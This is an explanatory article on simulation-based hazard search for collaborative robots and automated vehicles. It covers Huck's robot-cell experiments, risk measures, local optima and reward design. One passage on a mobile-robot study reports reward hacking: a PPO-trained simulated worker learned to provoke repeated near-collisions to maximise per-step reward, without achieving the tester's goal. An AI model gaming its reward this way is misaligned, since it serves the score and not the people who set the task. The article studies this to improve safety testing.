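# Why risk-guided search can settle on near-misses and miss the worst hazard in a scenario

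## How a search in simulation looks for hazards

Simulation-based hazard search tests robots, vehicles and other automated systems for safety flaws before people work or travel near them. Engineers model the machine and its surroundings on a computer, add simulated people or vehicles, and let an algorithm vary their actions until something dangerous happens or the computing time runs out. Most published examples come from automated driving, according to Huck's doctoral thesis, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2024). A smaller body of work, including Huck's, concerns industrial robots that share a workspace with people.

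Factories mostly rely on experienced people to think of hazards. European Union law requires a risk assessment of factory machinery, and ISO 12100, the general standard for these assessments, recommends techniques such as brainstorming and provides checklists. Huck interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry and surveyed 28 more. A majority used office software such as spreadsheets, and none reported using any of the newer methods from the research literature.

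That is workable for a simple installation. In a complicated one, a flaw can lie in the timing between a sensor, a braking robot and a person who does something unexpected, and it may appear in only a few situations. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) explain in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* that simulating only what workers are expected to do can leave critical hazards undiscovered, while simulating everything they might do takes more computing power than anyone has.

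### The search problem

The *system under test* is the robot, vehicle or controller whose safety is in question, together with its fences, sensors and tools. A *scenario* fixes the layout, the task and the starting state. A *behaviour* is one complete choice of actions and timings for the people or vehicles around the system. Many behaviours are possible within a scenario, and the search tries different ones.

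In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) define the search problem with five elements, ⟨S, U, A, φ, s₀⟩. S is the set of all states the simulator can be in, and s₀ is the starting state. A is the set of actions open to the simulated person. The function φ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Nobody writes φ as a formula, because the simulator computes it. U, the *unsafe set*, contains the states that break the stated safety limit. The task is to find a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … aₙ that leads from s₀ into U. They assume the robot responds deterministically, so the same actions always produce the same run and an engineer can replay it. A *hazard* is a flaw that allows some sequence of actions to reach U.

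Huck's smallest example puts a person on a grid at square (0, 0) and a working robot at (0, 3). Stepping into a monitored area around the robot triggers a stop, but the robot takes as long to halt as the person takes to walk two steps. If the person walks straight up, they spend two steps in the monitored area, so the robot has stopped by the time they reach it. If they walk two squares left, three up and two right, the route is longer, but they spend only one step in the monitored area and reach the robot while it is still running.

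The unsafe set U here contains one state, in which the person is at (0, 3) and the robot is working. Anyone can write that state down without knowing which walks end there. In a realistic simulator, testers cannot list even the unsafe states. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) describes U as "only known implicitly". The tester states a rule, such as "no collisions with the robot", and a program can check any state it meets against that rule. Until someone runs the simulation, the tester doesn't know which states break the rule, whether the system can reach one, or what a worker would have to do to get there.

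Testers search for hazards by sampling. Each simulation run follows one path through the states, and the program checks whether any state along it lies in U. In principle, one could compute and check every reachable state, but Huck rules this out for detailed 3D simulators because they calculate motion numerically and have no simple equations to analyze.

### How hard a robot may touch a person

The tester decides what goes into the unsafe set. In their 2020 experiments, Huck and colleagues used a strict rule that allowed contact only when the robot was standing still. Robots that work closely with people often cannot meet this rule. The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 therefore allows a mode called power and force limiting, in which a robot may bump into a person as long as force and pressure stay below limits that vary by body region.

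Early in a design there is no physical robot to measure, so the specification includes a simple estimate, which Huck sets out. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass m_R is roughly half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. The body part has a mass m_H and a stiffness k. The two masses combine into μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H). Setting the energy of motion, ½μv², equal to the energy stored in the compressed spring, F²/2k, gives the peak force:

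F = v√(kμ)

where v is the relative speed at contact. Force rises in proportion to speed, so touching a slow part of a robot arm can be harmless when touching a fast part of the same arm is not. Clamping makes matters worse. A hand pinned against a table cannot recoil, which amounts to giving it infinite mass, and μ rises to m_R. If the two masses had been equal, pinning the hand would raise the force by about 40 per cent. Huck calls the model strongly simplified. Real collisions are nonlinear, and pressure is especially hard to estimate because the area of contact depends on how the body deforms.

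With this estimate Huck and colleagues defined the unsafe set of their 2021 experiments as

U = {s : d = 0 and F > F_max}

where d is the distance between person and robot and F_max the limit for the body region concerned. Contact alone does not put a state in U; the force has to exceed the limit as well. The definition errs on the side of caution, since it uses the robot's speed at the point of contact and ignores its direction, so a robot moving away from the person can also count as a violation. Somebody still has to replay each finding and decide whether it could happen in a real workplace.

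The safety standards have changed since these experiments. Huck's force limits come from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, whereas an engineer designing a robot cell today would start from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that this edition consolidates the previously separate ISO/TS 15066, and The Robot Report likewise describes the requirements for collaborative robots in Part 1 as former content of the specification. The contents list of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the British version of Part 2, includes clauses on power and force limiting and on biomechanical limits. ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published, confirmed in 2022 and now due for revision, and ISO (2025) describes the new Part 2 as complementing it. A different force limit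 would shift the border of the unsafe set and might turn a particular permitted contact into a violation, but the search problem would have the same form.

### Why testers need a score

The simulated worker in the 2021 experiments had six ways of walking, including standing still, and six upper-body postures, which makes 36 combined actions. Each action lasted 200 milliseconds, and a behaviour was a sequence of eight, so it lasted 1.6 seconds, enough to walk about two and a half metres. There are 36⁸ possible sequences, about 2.8 trillion, and simulating them all in real time would take about 143,000 years. Huck and colleagues gave each search a *simulation budget*, the number of runs it may use, of 320, enough to try roughly one sequence in nine billion. They had already kept the list of actions short by leaving out arm movements and checking separately at each step whether the robot was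 within the worker's reach.

The crudest way to use the available simulation runs is to draw behaviours at random. This finds hazards when enough behaviours lead to them, but it ignores the results of earlier runs. An algorithm that learns from those results gets very little information from a yes/no test, because nearly every run returns "no" when unsafe states are rare. A behaviour that brought a worker's hand within a centimetre of a fast-moving arm would get the same result as one in which the worker stood by the far wall, so the algorithm would have no basis for searching near one rather than the other.

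Ideally, the search would receive the distance from each run to the nearest unsafe state, but computing that distance requires knowing where the unsafe states are, which is what the search is meant to find out. Testers therefore steer the search with a stand-in called a *risk measure*, a number computed from quantities available in the simulator, such as distance, speed or estimated contact force. Huck calculates it at every time step and keeps the highest value of the run. Safety engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, but this measure leaves out likelihood. Estimating likelihood would take a trustworthy model of how often workers do each thing, and Huck had none.

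In each iteration, the algorithm proposes a behaviour, such as three steps forward, a turn to the left and a lean. The simulator returns to the starting state and runs the behaviour with the robot's response. At every step, the program checks the state against the safety rule and calculates the risk measure. If a state breaks the rule, the run stops and the program logs the sequence for an engineer to replay. Otherwise, the run ends after the eighth action. In both cases, the algorithm receives a score, which it uses in choosing the next behaviour.

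Suppose that walking straight towards the robot scores low because a laser scanner stops the arm early, and that skirting the scanner's field scores higher. The search will then tend to propose variations on skirting the field. Huck's main algorithm, *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), does this by building a tree of action sequences and returning more often to branches whose runs have scored well on average, while still trying some others.

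### Two hills

A map can show every possible behaviour as a point, with similar behaviours close together and the risk measure as the height of the ground. In this example, the map has two hills, one broad and low, the other narrow and high. The safety limit is a height between their summits, so only the upper part of the narrow hill is in the unsafe set.

A search that accepts only small improvements moves uphill from its starting point. From most of this map, uphill leads to the top of the broad hill, where the search stops at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves on the risk measure, although a better one exists elsewhere. All the starting behaviours from which a given local search reaches the same optimum make up that optimum's *basin of attraction*, here the slopes of the broad hill. The summit also lies below the safety limit, so the behaviour there is a *near-miss*,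 one that has a high risk measure but never enters the unsafe set. Under force limits, a near-miss can be an actual collision, as long as the force stays within those limits, and one of the 2021 searches in a robot cell ended at such a collision.

A search that only climbs towards higher risk stops at whichever peak its starting point leads to, even if another peak is higher. If 95 per cent of starting points led to the near-miss, a single search from a random point would miss the hazard 19 times in 20, whether the worst behaviour exceeded the limit slightly or tenfold.

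Real searches fit this picture only loosely. What counts as a small change depends on the algorithm. If it means swapping one of a behaviour's eight actions for any of 35 alternatives, every behaviour has 8 × 35 = 280 neighbours, and trying them all to confirm that a behaviour is a local optimum would use most of a budget of 320 runs. MCTS does not climb from neighbour to neighbour, but it can still get stuck near a local optimum because it prefers branches that have scored well. The safety limit corresponds to a single height on the map only when the risk measure tracks the quantity that the limit restricts, such as contact force as a share of the permitted force. If the measure is based on distance or speed, a behaviour that breaks the limit may sit lower on the map than one that does not.

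### Three ways to come up short

This kind of testing, which engineers call *falsification*, searches for one violation of a stated requirement. Finding one shows that the system, at least as modelled, is unsafe in that scenario. Failing to find one does not show that the system is safe, and Huck and colleagues say outright that their method cannot guarantee safety. Formal verification can guarantee properties of a mathematical model of the system by checking it exhaustively. However, that model usually has to be much coarser than a simulation, for example with the workspace reduced to a few large zones, and the guarantee applies to the real machine only as far as the model resembles it. Huck treats this trade-off between detail and exhaustiveness as a basic constraint on the whole field.

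A search may miss a violation that exists. It may have settled on a near-miss or used up its search budget in parts of the map where little happens. The result then looks the same as the result of searching a safe system. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a known flaw in the model, repeat the search with different random seeds, and calculate the *miss rate*, the share of searches that fail to find the hazard.

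Finding the same violation repeatedly is less misleading, because an engineer reading the log will notice it. In the procedure that Huck and colleagues described in 2020, the engineer repairs the flaw in the model and starts the search again, so the search can no longer return to that violation, but this requires one round of redesign for each hazard.

A search can also find a mild violation and miss a severe one in the same scenario. If two peaks in risk both exceed the safety limit and the search stops at the lower one, it has still solved the formal problem, because the unsafe set includes a contact slightly over the permitted force as well as a crushing blow to the head. An engineer who fixes the mild flaw has no sign that a worse one remains. Huck and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their algorithm was not yet suited to local optima or to scenarios with several hazards. One of the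 open problems they listed was how to avoid rediscovering one hazard while missing others that might be more critical.

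## A robot-cell search that stopped at a collision within the force limit

Huck and colleagues warned in 2021 that their algorithm was not yet suited to local optima, and one of their own searches is an example. They built six simulated robot workplaces, planted a safety flaw in each, and used MCTS to steer a virtual worker. The worker exposed the flaw in 59 of 60 searches. In the other one, the worker touched the robot with a force within the limit, and the search settled there, although a harmful collision was possible on the other side of the cell.

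### Six workplaces with planted flaws

The simulations ran in CoppeliaSim, a robotics simulator, with its standard human figure as the worker. The worker chose among the 36 combinations of steps and postures, and the program counted it as contact whenever the robot came within arm's reach.

In each workplace, Huck and colleagues weakened a protective measure so that it still worked most of the time. Two robots on an assembly line each had a laser scanner monitoring the floor around it, but the two areas did not overlap in the middle. A worker could walk in through the right-hand area, which stopped the right-hand robot, then turn and reach the left-hand robot while it was still moving. In another workplace, a plexiglass barrier had an opening for feeding in parts, and the robot passed too close behind it. In a third workplace, the robot took too long to stop when somebody crossed the light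 curtain at the entrance to its cell. A worker who entered just as the arm passed a certain point could reach its protruding elbow joint.

Two of the flaws involved the force limits. At an open table, a scanner slowed the robot when somebody approached, enough to make contact with the arms or upper body acceptable. But a worker who leaned over the table could put their head in the robot's path, and the limit for the head is stricter. In the other case, a robot reached past a light curtain to fetch a workpiece. It moved slowly enough to be harmless with an empty gripper, but the workpiece added to its effective mass and raised the contact force over the limit. This flaw appeared only if the worker arrived after the robot had gripped the workpiece and before it had pulled back behind the curtain.

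The sixth flaw, a sensor mat that was too narrow, is the one that a guided search missed.

Huck and colleagues compared MCTS with a random-search baseline. In each run, MCTS follows the tree of actions it has built so far, adds an action it has not yet tried at that point, and fills the remaining steps at random. It then passes the score back to every branch it used. Each method searched each workplace ten times with different random seeds, for 120 searches in total, and neither had information about the planted flaws. The figures below show the number of runs, or iterations, before the first unsafe state. Each search had a budget of 320 runs, and searches that never reached an unsafe state are recorded as 320.

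| Planted flaw | Random: misses in 10 | Random: mean iterations | MCTS: misses in 10 | MCTS: mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor mat covers only the front of the cell | 4 | 203.4 | 1 | 131.6 |
| Scanner areas of two robots do not overlap | 2 | 174.3 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 0 | 37.4 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Worker's head can enter the path of a slowed robot | 1 | 115.8 | 0 | 83.1 |
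| Robot stops too slowly behind a light curtain | 0 | 28.5 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Workpiece adds mass outside a light curtain | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 24.6 |
| All six workplaces | 7 of 60 | 105 | 1 of 60 | 57 |

(For the feed opening, Huck's dissertation prints 12.8 MCTS iterations, but in the 2021 paper 12.8 is the standard deviation and the mean is 16.3.)

Using the risk measure to guide the search helped in all six workplaces. On average, MCTS needed a little over half as many iterations as random search, and it missed one hazard while random search missed seven. Sixty searches per method are too few to estimate either miss rate precisely, but these results give no reason to think a tester would do better by ignoring the risk scores.

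However, the hazards were fairly easy to find. Random search found three of the six every time. Even in the sensor-mat cell, the hardest case, it missed the hazard in only four of ten searches. If every random run has the same chance of reaching the hazard, that implies a chance of roughly one in 350 per run, which also fits the observed average of 203 iterations. None of the six workplaces contained a flaw that only one behaviour in a million exposes, which would be a far harder test.

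Huck and colleagues had seen a similar advantage in 2020, when they tested searches on one industrial cell with three planted flaws. Each search had 200 runs. Random search exposed the flaws in 3, 3 and 8 of ten searches respectively, and MCTS exposed them in 10, 8 and 10. A variant of MCTS that commits to the most promising action after a set number of runs, and continues from there, exposed them in 10, 9 and 10.

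### Two collisions in one cell

The missed hazard was in the workplace that the 2021 paper calls Scenario 2. Fences enclose the robot on three sides. The front is open, and a floor mat there stops the robot when somebody steps on it. The mat does not extend to the left or right of the cell, so a worker can walk around it and reach past the end of the fence while the robot is still running.

On the left, the worker meets a part of the robot that moves fast enough to exceed the force limit. On the right, the worker can reach the robot only near its base, which moves so slowly that the contact force stays below F_max. The right-hand collision is therefore outside the unsafe set.

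The right-hand collision is the lower of two peaks in the risk score. If the worker leans a little differently or takes a slightly different path, they still touch the same slow part of the robot. To reach the harmful collision, the search has to change several steps of the worker's behaviour at once so that the worker goes around the other end of the mat. Most behaviours in between score lower, because a worker who heads straight for the robot steps on the mat, which stops the robot.

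In nine of the ten MCTS searches, the worker got to the left-hand side anyway. Huck replayed the tenth with the same random seed and saw the worker walk around the mat to the right and reach in near the base. Huck concluded that the search had converged on a local optimum of the risk measure.

This search would not have shown an engineer any violation. Repairing the model and searching again would not have helped either, because a permitted collision leaves nothing to repair. If the engineer had happened to extend the mat on the right anyway, that would have removed the near-miss, and the next search could not have settled on it.

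The replay shows where the search ended, but it doesn't prove that the near-miss alone kept it from the hazard. Random search has no tendency to settle anywhere, and it missed the same hazard in four of ten searches because few behaviours reach it. A guided search can run out of iterations before finding the hazard for the same reason. Extending the mat on the right only and repeating the searches could separate the two explanations. If MCTS then missed the left-hand collision less often, the near-miss was responsible for some of the misses. With a miss rate around one in ten, that comparison would take many more than ten searches of each version.

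### How the reward values a near-miss

MCTS does not receive the risk measure directly. In these experiments, a formula first turned it into a reward, which Huck gives in the appendix to his dissertation:

- R = R_E if the run enters the unsafe set
- R = −1/r if the run completes its last action without entering the unsafe set
- R = 0 after every earlier action

R_E is a constant, specified only as non-negative. The dissertation takes r to be the highest risk value reached during the run. The 2021 paper calls this quantity the danger level. It is 0.01 for a worker who stays far from the robot. Near a moving part it can rise to a ceiling of 1. In contact it is

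r = F/F_max

so a contact at 90 per cent of the permitted force has a danger level of 0.9.

| Situation that sets the danger level | r | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worker stays far away | 0.01 | −100 |
| Contact at 10 per cent of the limit | 0.1 | −10 |
| Contact at 50 per cent of the limit | 0.5 | −2 |
| Contact at 90 per cent of the limit | 0.9 | −1.11 |
| Violation | above 1 | R_E, which is 0 or more |

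A search that moves from a distant worker to a contact at 90 per cent of the force limit gains about 99 points. Moving from there to a violation gains another 1.11 points plus R_E. If R_E were zero, the search would already have nearly 99 per cent of the available improvement at the near-miss. These figures come from the published formula, with 90 per cent chosen as an example, and Huck does not give this explanation himself. He reports that the force stayed below the limit in the search that missed the hazard. He attributes the miss to the local optimum but does not blame the shape of the reward.

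The value of R_E is unknown, but it cannot explain the failed search. The algorithm receives R_E only after a run has entered the unsafe set, so until then even a large R_E gives it no reason to go there. R_E also cannot have affected any of the iteration counts, which stop at the first violation. It would matter in a search that continued past that point. A contact just over the limit earns the same R_E as one at three times the limit, so this reward gives the algorithm no reason to look for the more severe violation.

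Taking the reciprocal never changes which of two permitted runs scores higher, because a larger r always gives a larger −1/r. But it does change averages, and MCTS compares branches by their average score. Suppose nine runs along one branch reach a danger level of 1 and the tenth goes to the far wall. That branch averages −10.9, which is worse than a branch where every run ends in contact at 10 per cent of the limit.

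The pseudocode in Huck's dissertation returns the risk value itself as the score, not its reciprocal. With the same danger levels, the score would then rise by 0.89 points from a distant worker to a contact at 90 per cent of the limit, and by another 0.1 from there to the limit. That last step would be about a tenth of the total gain instead of about a hundredth. A contact at three times the limit would also score three times as high as one exactly at the limit. The experiments used the reciprocal, so it is unknown whether the failed search would have succeeded with this score.

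The 2021 danger level has another quirk. A fast part that passes very close to the worker without touching can reach the ceiling of 1 and earn −1, slightly more than a contact at 90 per cent of the limit. The dissertation presents a version that removes this overlap:

- r = 0 if v_R ≤ v_crit
- r = e^(−d) if v_R > v_crit and d > 0
- r = F/F_max + 1 if v_R > v_crit and d = 0

Here d is the distance between person and robot, v_R is the speed of the robot's fastest part, and v_crit is the speed below which the user considers the robot harmless (0.25 metres per second in Huck's illustration). With d in metres, a worker one metre away scores 0.37 and a worker ten centimetres away scores 0.90. The 1 added in the last line makes every contact with a moving robot score higher than every close pass.

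This version still does little to help the search choose between the two ends of the sensor mat. Because v_R is the speed of the fastest part anywhere on the robot, a worker ten centimetres from the slow base gets the same score as one ten centimetres from the fast end of the arm. The scores differ only on contact, when the formula includes the estimated force.

Huck advises testers to build the risk measure from the same quantities as the safety rule, so that behaviours that break the rule also get the highest risk values. Otherwise, he warns, a search may maximize risk without breaking the rule. In Scenario 2, the rule and the measure both used contact force, and the harmful collision had a higher risk value than the collision within the force limit where the search stopped. A well-matched measure gives the hazard the highest value, but it doesn't ensure that the search will find it.

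### Near-collisions that pay better than collisions

Huck's dissertation also describes a case in which the reward itself made a near-miss the better choice. A mobile robot delivers parts across a factory floor. Ceiling cameras track the workers, and the robot's controller predicts their movements to plan a path around them. If that fails, laser scanners at the front and back trigger a stop. The simulated worker could choose any walking speed and turning rate within a range, so Huck replaced MCTS with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can handle such continuous choices. A state counted as unsafe if the worker and the robot collided with a relative movement above a critical limit.

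Huck tried two reward schemes. The first rewarded the worker after every action and added up the rewards. The second gave one reward at the end of the run, based on the highest value reached during it. The worker learned to provoke one near-collision after another under the first scheme, because a real collision would have brought a higher immediate reward but ended the run and any further rewards. Huck classes this as *reward hacking*, in which an algorithm maximizes its reward without achieving what the user wanted. The behaviour virtually disappeared under the second scheme.

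The 2020 robot-cell experiment had a similar incentive built in. Its reward used a safety index

c = (d² + 1)e^(−v)

where d is the distance to the robot and v the speed of its fastest joint. The worker received 1/c after each of the first seven actions and a penalty of c at the end if no violation had occurred. Suppose the fastest joint moves at one metre per second. A worker who stays 30 centimetres away for the whole run collects about 17 points. One who touches the robot on the third action, after two steps at the same distance, collects about 8, because the run ends there. (This too is arithmetic on the formula, and it assumes that the algorithm adds up the payments within a run.) The two MCTS variants still exposed the flaws in 57 of 60 searches. A worker who keeps hovering near a moving robot is likely to touch it sooner or later, and a single contact was enough for success.

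By 2021, Huck and colleagues had stopped rewarding intermediate steps. This removes the incentive to hover, but a search can still settle on a permitted collision. The search that got stuck beside the sensor mat was already being rewarded only at the end.

The mobile-robot study also compared how varied the discovered collisions were. Both versions of the guided search found significantly more critical collisions than random search, and the version with a single reward generally did better than the one with a running total. However, the collisions were only slightly more varied than those from random search. For an engineer who wants to know whether a worse hazard remains, fifty versions of one collision are much less useful than two different ones. Some of the collisions the guided search found were still specific. In one, the worker waited for the robot to pass and then stepped into a gap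 between the areas covered by its front and rear scanners.

### What Huck left open, and later work

Huck regards missed hazards as a risk of every method that samples behaviours instead of checking them all, and he presents his own methods as an addition to existing hazard analysis. Some of the limitations he lists would remain even with a perfect search algorithm. No search can find a hazard that takes more actions to reach than a run allows. A run in the 2020 experiment lasted only 1.6 seconds, and Huck and colleagues started the worker at one end of the cell for the first flaw and at the other end for the remaining two. Too short a list of actions can also make a hazard impossible to reach, but a long list makes the number of possible behaviours grow enormously. Huck gives no general rule for balancing these two problems and says that it takes some intuition about which events matter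 for safety.

To address incomplete searches, Huck's dissertation uses a two-level method, which lists potentially dangerous action sequences on a simplified model and then simulates them. Its suggestions for future work include measuring coverage, or how much of the system's behaviour a search has exercised. In Scenario 2, an engineer could have used such a measure to check whether the worker had tried both ends of the mat. The dissertation also suggests clustering similar results, since many different behaviours can expose the same flaw.

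The survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) credits Huck and colleagues with formalizing hazard analysis as a search problem. It also notes that safety testing often lacks universal, firmly defined rules, so its evaluation depends on context. The closest later experiment, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), uses an AI model that processes images and text to generate test scenarios in which a mobile robot encounters people. Its evaluation counts collisions with people and the seconds the robot stands still.

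It also measures how much the scenarios differ from one another. One measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one description of a person's task into another. A second compares the paths that robots and people take over time. A search that kept sending the worker around the right-hand end of a mat would score low on path diversity, which would be a useful warning. The collision count would be less informative, because it treats a light touch near a robot's base the same as a blow from the fast end of its arm.

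## How the risk measure can rank a near-miss above the route to a worse hazard

In the sensor-mat cell, one search stopped at the permitted collision even though the harmful one had a higher risk value. Until a run breaks the safety limit, the algorithm can learn only from runs that stayed within it, so where it searches next depends on how the risk measure ranks those runs.

A risk measure describes only what happened in a run, so two runs with the same score can differ greatly in what a small change would lead to. Ideally, the top score would go to the run that a small change could turn into a severe violation. In practice, it often goes to a run in which two objects came close, or touched within the permitted force, and small changes to that run may lead to nothing worse.

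### What the common measures leave out

Minimum distance is the simplest measure. A simulator can calculate it at every step, and it usually changes gradually as the behaviour changes, which helps guide the search. However, it ignores speed and reaches zero at the first touch, so a sleeve brushing a stationary arm and a hand crushed against a table both score zero.

Distance can even mislead about which run came closest to breaking a distance rule. Slow vehicles need less room than fast ones, so the run with the smallest gap may break no rule at all, as Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out. They subtract the required safe distance from the actual distance and search for the lowest result:

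f = min over time of (d(t) − safeDist(t))

One way to calculate the safe distance is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Intel's Mobileye. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, give its formula for one car following another:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it reacts and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at up to B. Suppose ρ is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Two cars travelling at 5 metres per second then need a gap of about 10.6 metres, and at 30 metres per second they need about 103. A 12-metre gap at the lower speed satisfies the rule, while a 60-metre gap at the higher speed is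 43 metres too short. Minimum distance ranks the slow pair as more dangerous, while the formula from Hauer and colleagues ranks the fast pair first. That formula still counts a five-metre shortfall the same at any speed, so it indicates little about how hard the cars would hit.

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios, uses 0.5 seconds as its threshold for an unsafe event and 1 second for a near-miss. A car closing at half a metre per second on a bumper 20 centimetres away has 0.4 seconds left and counts as unsafe. One closing at 20 metres per second from 22 metres away has 1.1 seconds left and counts as safe, although its collision would be far worse. The formula applies only while the rear car is faster. If it is never faster, the run has no time to collision, and the search cannot rank such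 runs against each other.

This basic version considers only vehicles moving along the same line. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version that also works for crossing and turning traffic. It predicts the area each road user will occupy and returns the earliest time the areas overlap. Another measure for crossing traffic, post-encroachment time, is the time between one vehicle leaving a shared patch of road and the next one reaching it. A half-second gap gets the same score whether the vehicle involved is a bicycle or a lorry.

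According to *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026), researchers mostly use risk measures to assess traffic or check rules, and less often to control scenario generation. Guiding a search is harder than assessing finished runs, because the measure must also rank uneventful runs usefully.

Collision speed and collision force measure severity rather than closeness. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, reports the relative speed at impact separately from the share of runs that end in a collision. For robots, contact force is more informative than collision speed. But neither can be measured before contact, so a search guided by force alone would score every run without contact as zero and have no guidance until the first contact.

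### Adding scores together

Testers often combine several measures, hoping that one will capture what another misses. *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento et al., 2025) scores simulated encounters at road intersections from 0 to 22. A collision is worth 10 points. Minimum distance, the distance at the moment of highest approach speed, and the time to collision at that moment are worth up to 4 points each. A near-miss can therefore score 12, more than a collision that gets no points from the other three measures.

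In principle, this scoring ranks some near-misses above some collisions. That may rarely happen in a simulation, because colliding vehicles are also close together and should earn the 4 points for minimum distance. The score has a clearer weakness in ranking collisions against each other, since impact speed earns no points of its own. Two collisions in the top band of every measure both score 22, even if one is far more violent. The bands also hide small improvements, since any minimum distance in the lowest band earns the same 4 points.

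Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,000 simulations with random parameters and 18,000 with a genetic algorithm, which keeps, combines and alters the best scenarios found so far. They report that the guided search produced significantly more high-risk cases. Because the two searches differed in both guidance and algorithm, comparing them cannot show whether another score would have done better.

Weighting the measures in a combined score raises a similar difficulty. *SG-CADVLM* (2026), a scenario generator based on an AI model that processes images and text, weights time to collision and collision probability more heavily than post-encroachment time and proximity. Any such weighting sets the trade-off between closeness and danger before anyone knows where the hazards are.

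In their search over pedestrian crossings, Karunakaran and colleagues used a reward that combined the RSS distance, a collision term, and the number of time steps the pedestrian spent inside the RSS distance. They rescaled this count to a small range because large values could interfere with learning. They had noticed that runs with more of these risky steps were more likely to end in a collision. The count is therefore a reasonable guide on average, but a pedestrian who walks beside a slow car for several seconds can accumulate more risky steps than one who steps in front of a fast car.

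### A harmless touch and a fast pass

Huck and colleagues combined closeness and severity differently in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, the second of their 2021 papers. They used the same three-part measure as in Huck's dissertation. It is zero below 250 millimetres per second and, above that speed, e^(−d) without contact and F/F_max + 1 on contact. They counted a state as unsafe if the score exceeded 1.7, which means a contact force above 70 per cent of the limit.

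| What happens in the run | Highest score | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves at 200 mm/s, one centimetre from the worker | 0 | No |
| Fast part passes 0.1 m from the worker | 0.90 | No |
| Contact at 60 per cent of the force limit | 1.60 | No |
| Contact at 150 per cent of the force limit | 2.50 | Yes |

Suppose one behaviour ends in the contact at 60 per cent of the force limit and another in the fast pass. If the worker in the second run had set off a fraction of a second earlier, the arm would have hit them at 150 per cent of the limit. In the first run, no small change raises the force above 70 per cent. The second run is a much better place to continue searching, but it scores only 0.90, while the first scores 1.60. Different numbers would not change this order, because the formula ranks every contact with a fast-moving robot above every pass.

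In Huck and colleagues' search, the ranking decided which behaviours received further simulation runs. Their simulated worker fetched parts from a storage station and put them down in front of a robot arm, which processed them and loaded them onto a driverless cart. Each behaviour consisted of six worksteps, such as picking up a part or waiting, plus a walking speed and a position for putting the part down. The search first ran sequences of worksteps with the usual speed and position, then ranked them by score. It used the remaining runs to vary the speed and position, with up to eight runs per sequence, starting with the highest-ranked sequence that was not already unsafe.

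With a budget of 300 runs, the first phase took 180 and left 120 for the second. If each sequence in the second phase used its full eight runs, only 15 sequences could be included. A sequence that had produced a fast pass would be left out if 15 others had produced permitted contacts.

Huck and colleagues also tried drawing sequences at random with probabilities proportional to their scores, so that low-ranked ones had a chance too. It found fewer hazardous sequences, as these averages over ten searches show:

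| Search | 300 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Random draw weighted by score | 11.9 | 23.7 |
| Random search | 17.2 | 26.7 |

The weighted draw wasted runs on low-risk sequences that were unlikely to expose a hazard. In this workplace, then, a high score usually indicated a good chance of finding one, at least when the budget allowed enough follow-up runs. The averages count hazardous sequences but don't measure their severity, and Huck and colleagues did not compare this risk measure with any other.

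The risk measure also gives a score of zero at any speed below 250 millimetres per second. A robot that stands still on the far side of the room therefore scores the same as one that moves at 240 millimetres per second beside the worker. If the robot stays slow in most runs, the scores give the search no information about which behaviours would make it speed up. At a distance of ten centimetres, a tiny increase in speed that crosses the threshold raises the score from 0 to 0.90. The score also stays at zero if a slow but heavy robot pins a hand.

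*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) found that flat regions like this make up most of the score landscape when testing whole software systems, and that search becomes easier when the scores take more distinct values. Guided search still did better than an unguided baseline on most of the systems. Robot simulations are a different setting, but the result suggests that a partly flat measure can still be worth using.

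The fast pass would rank higher if the measure multiplied closeness by an estimate of how hard the passing part would have hit. If the part would have hit with 150 per cent of the permitted force, the pass at 0.1 metres would score 1.5 × 0.90, or about 1.36. Contact at 60 per cent would score 0.6. Traffic researchers have long combined closeness and severity in a similar way. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists an index that combines time to collision with the severity of the possible collision.

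Huck and colleagues did not test such a change, and it would create new near-misses. A fast arm behind a solid plexiglass panel, ten centimetres from where the worker stands, would also score 1.36 even though the worker cannot touch it. A search could settle there, as it did at the slow base of the robot beside the sensor mat.

### Robustness values

Researchers who test vehicles and control software often write safety requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. "The speed stays below 120 for the first 30 seconds" is one such statement. From the requirement and the record of a run, a program can calculate a *robustness value*, a signed number that shows how far the run is from violating the requirement. Writing ρ for this value, the main rules are:

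- x > c has the value x − c, and x < c has the value c − x
- "not A" has the value −ρ(A)
- "A and B" has the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- "A or B" has the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- "always A" has the lowest value of A during the period
- "at some point A" has the highest value of A during the period

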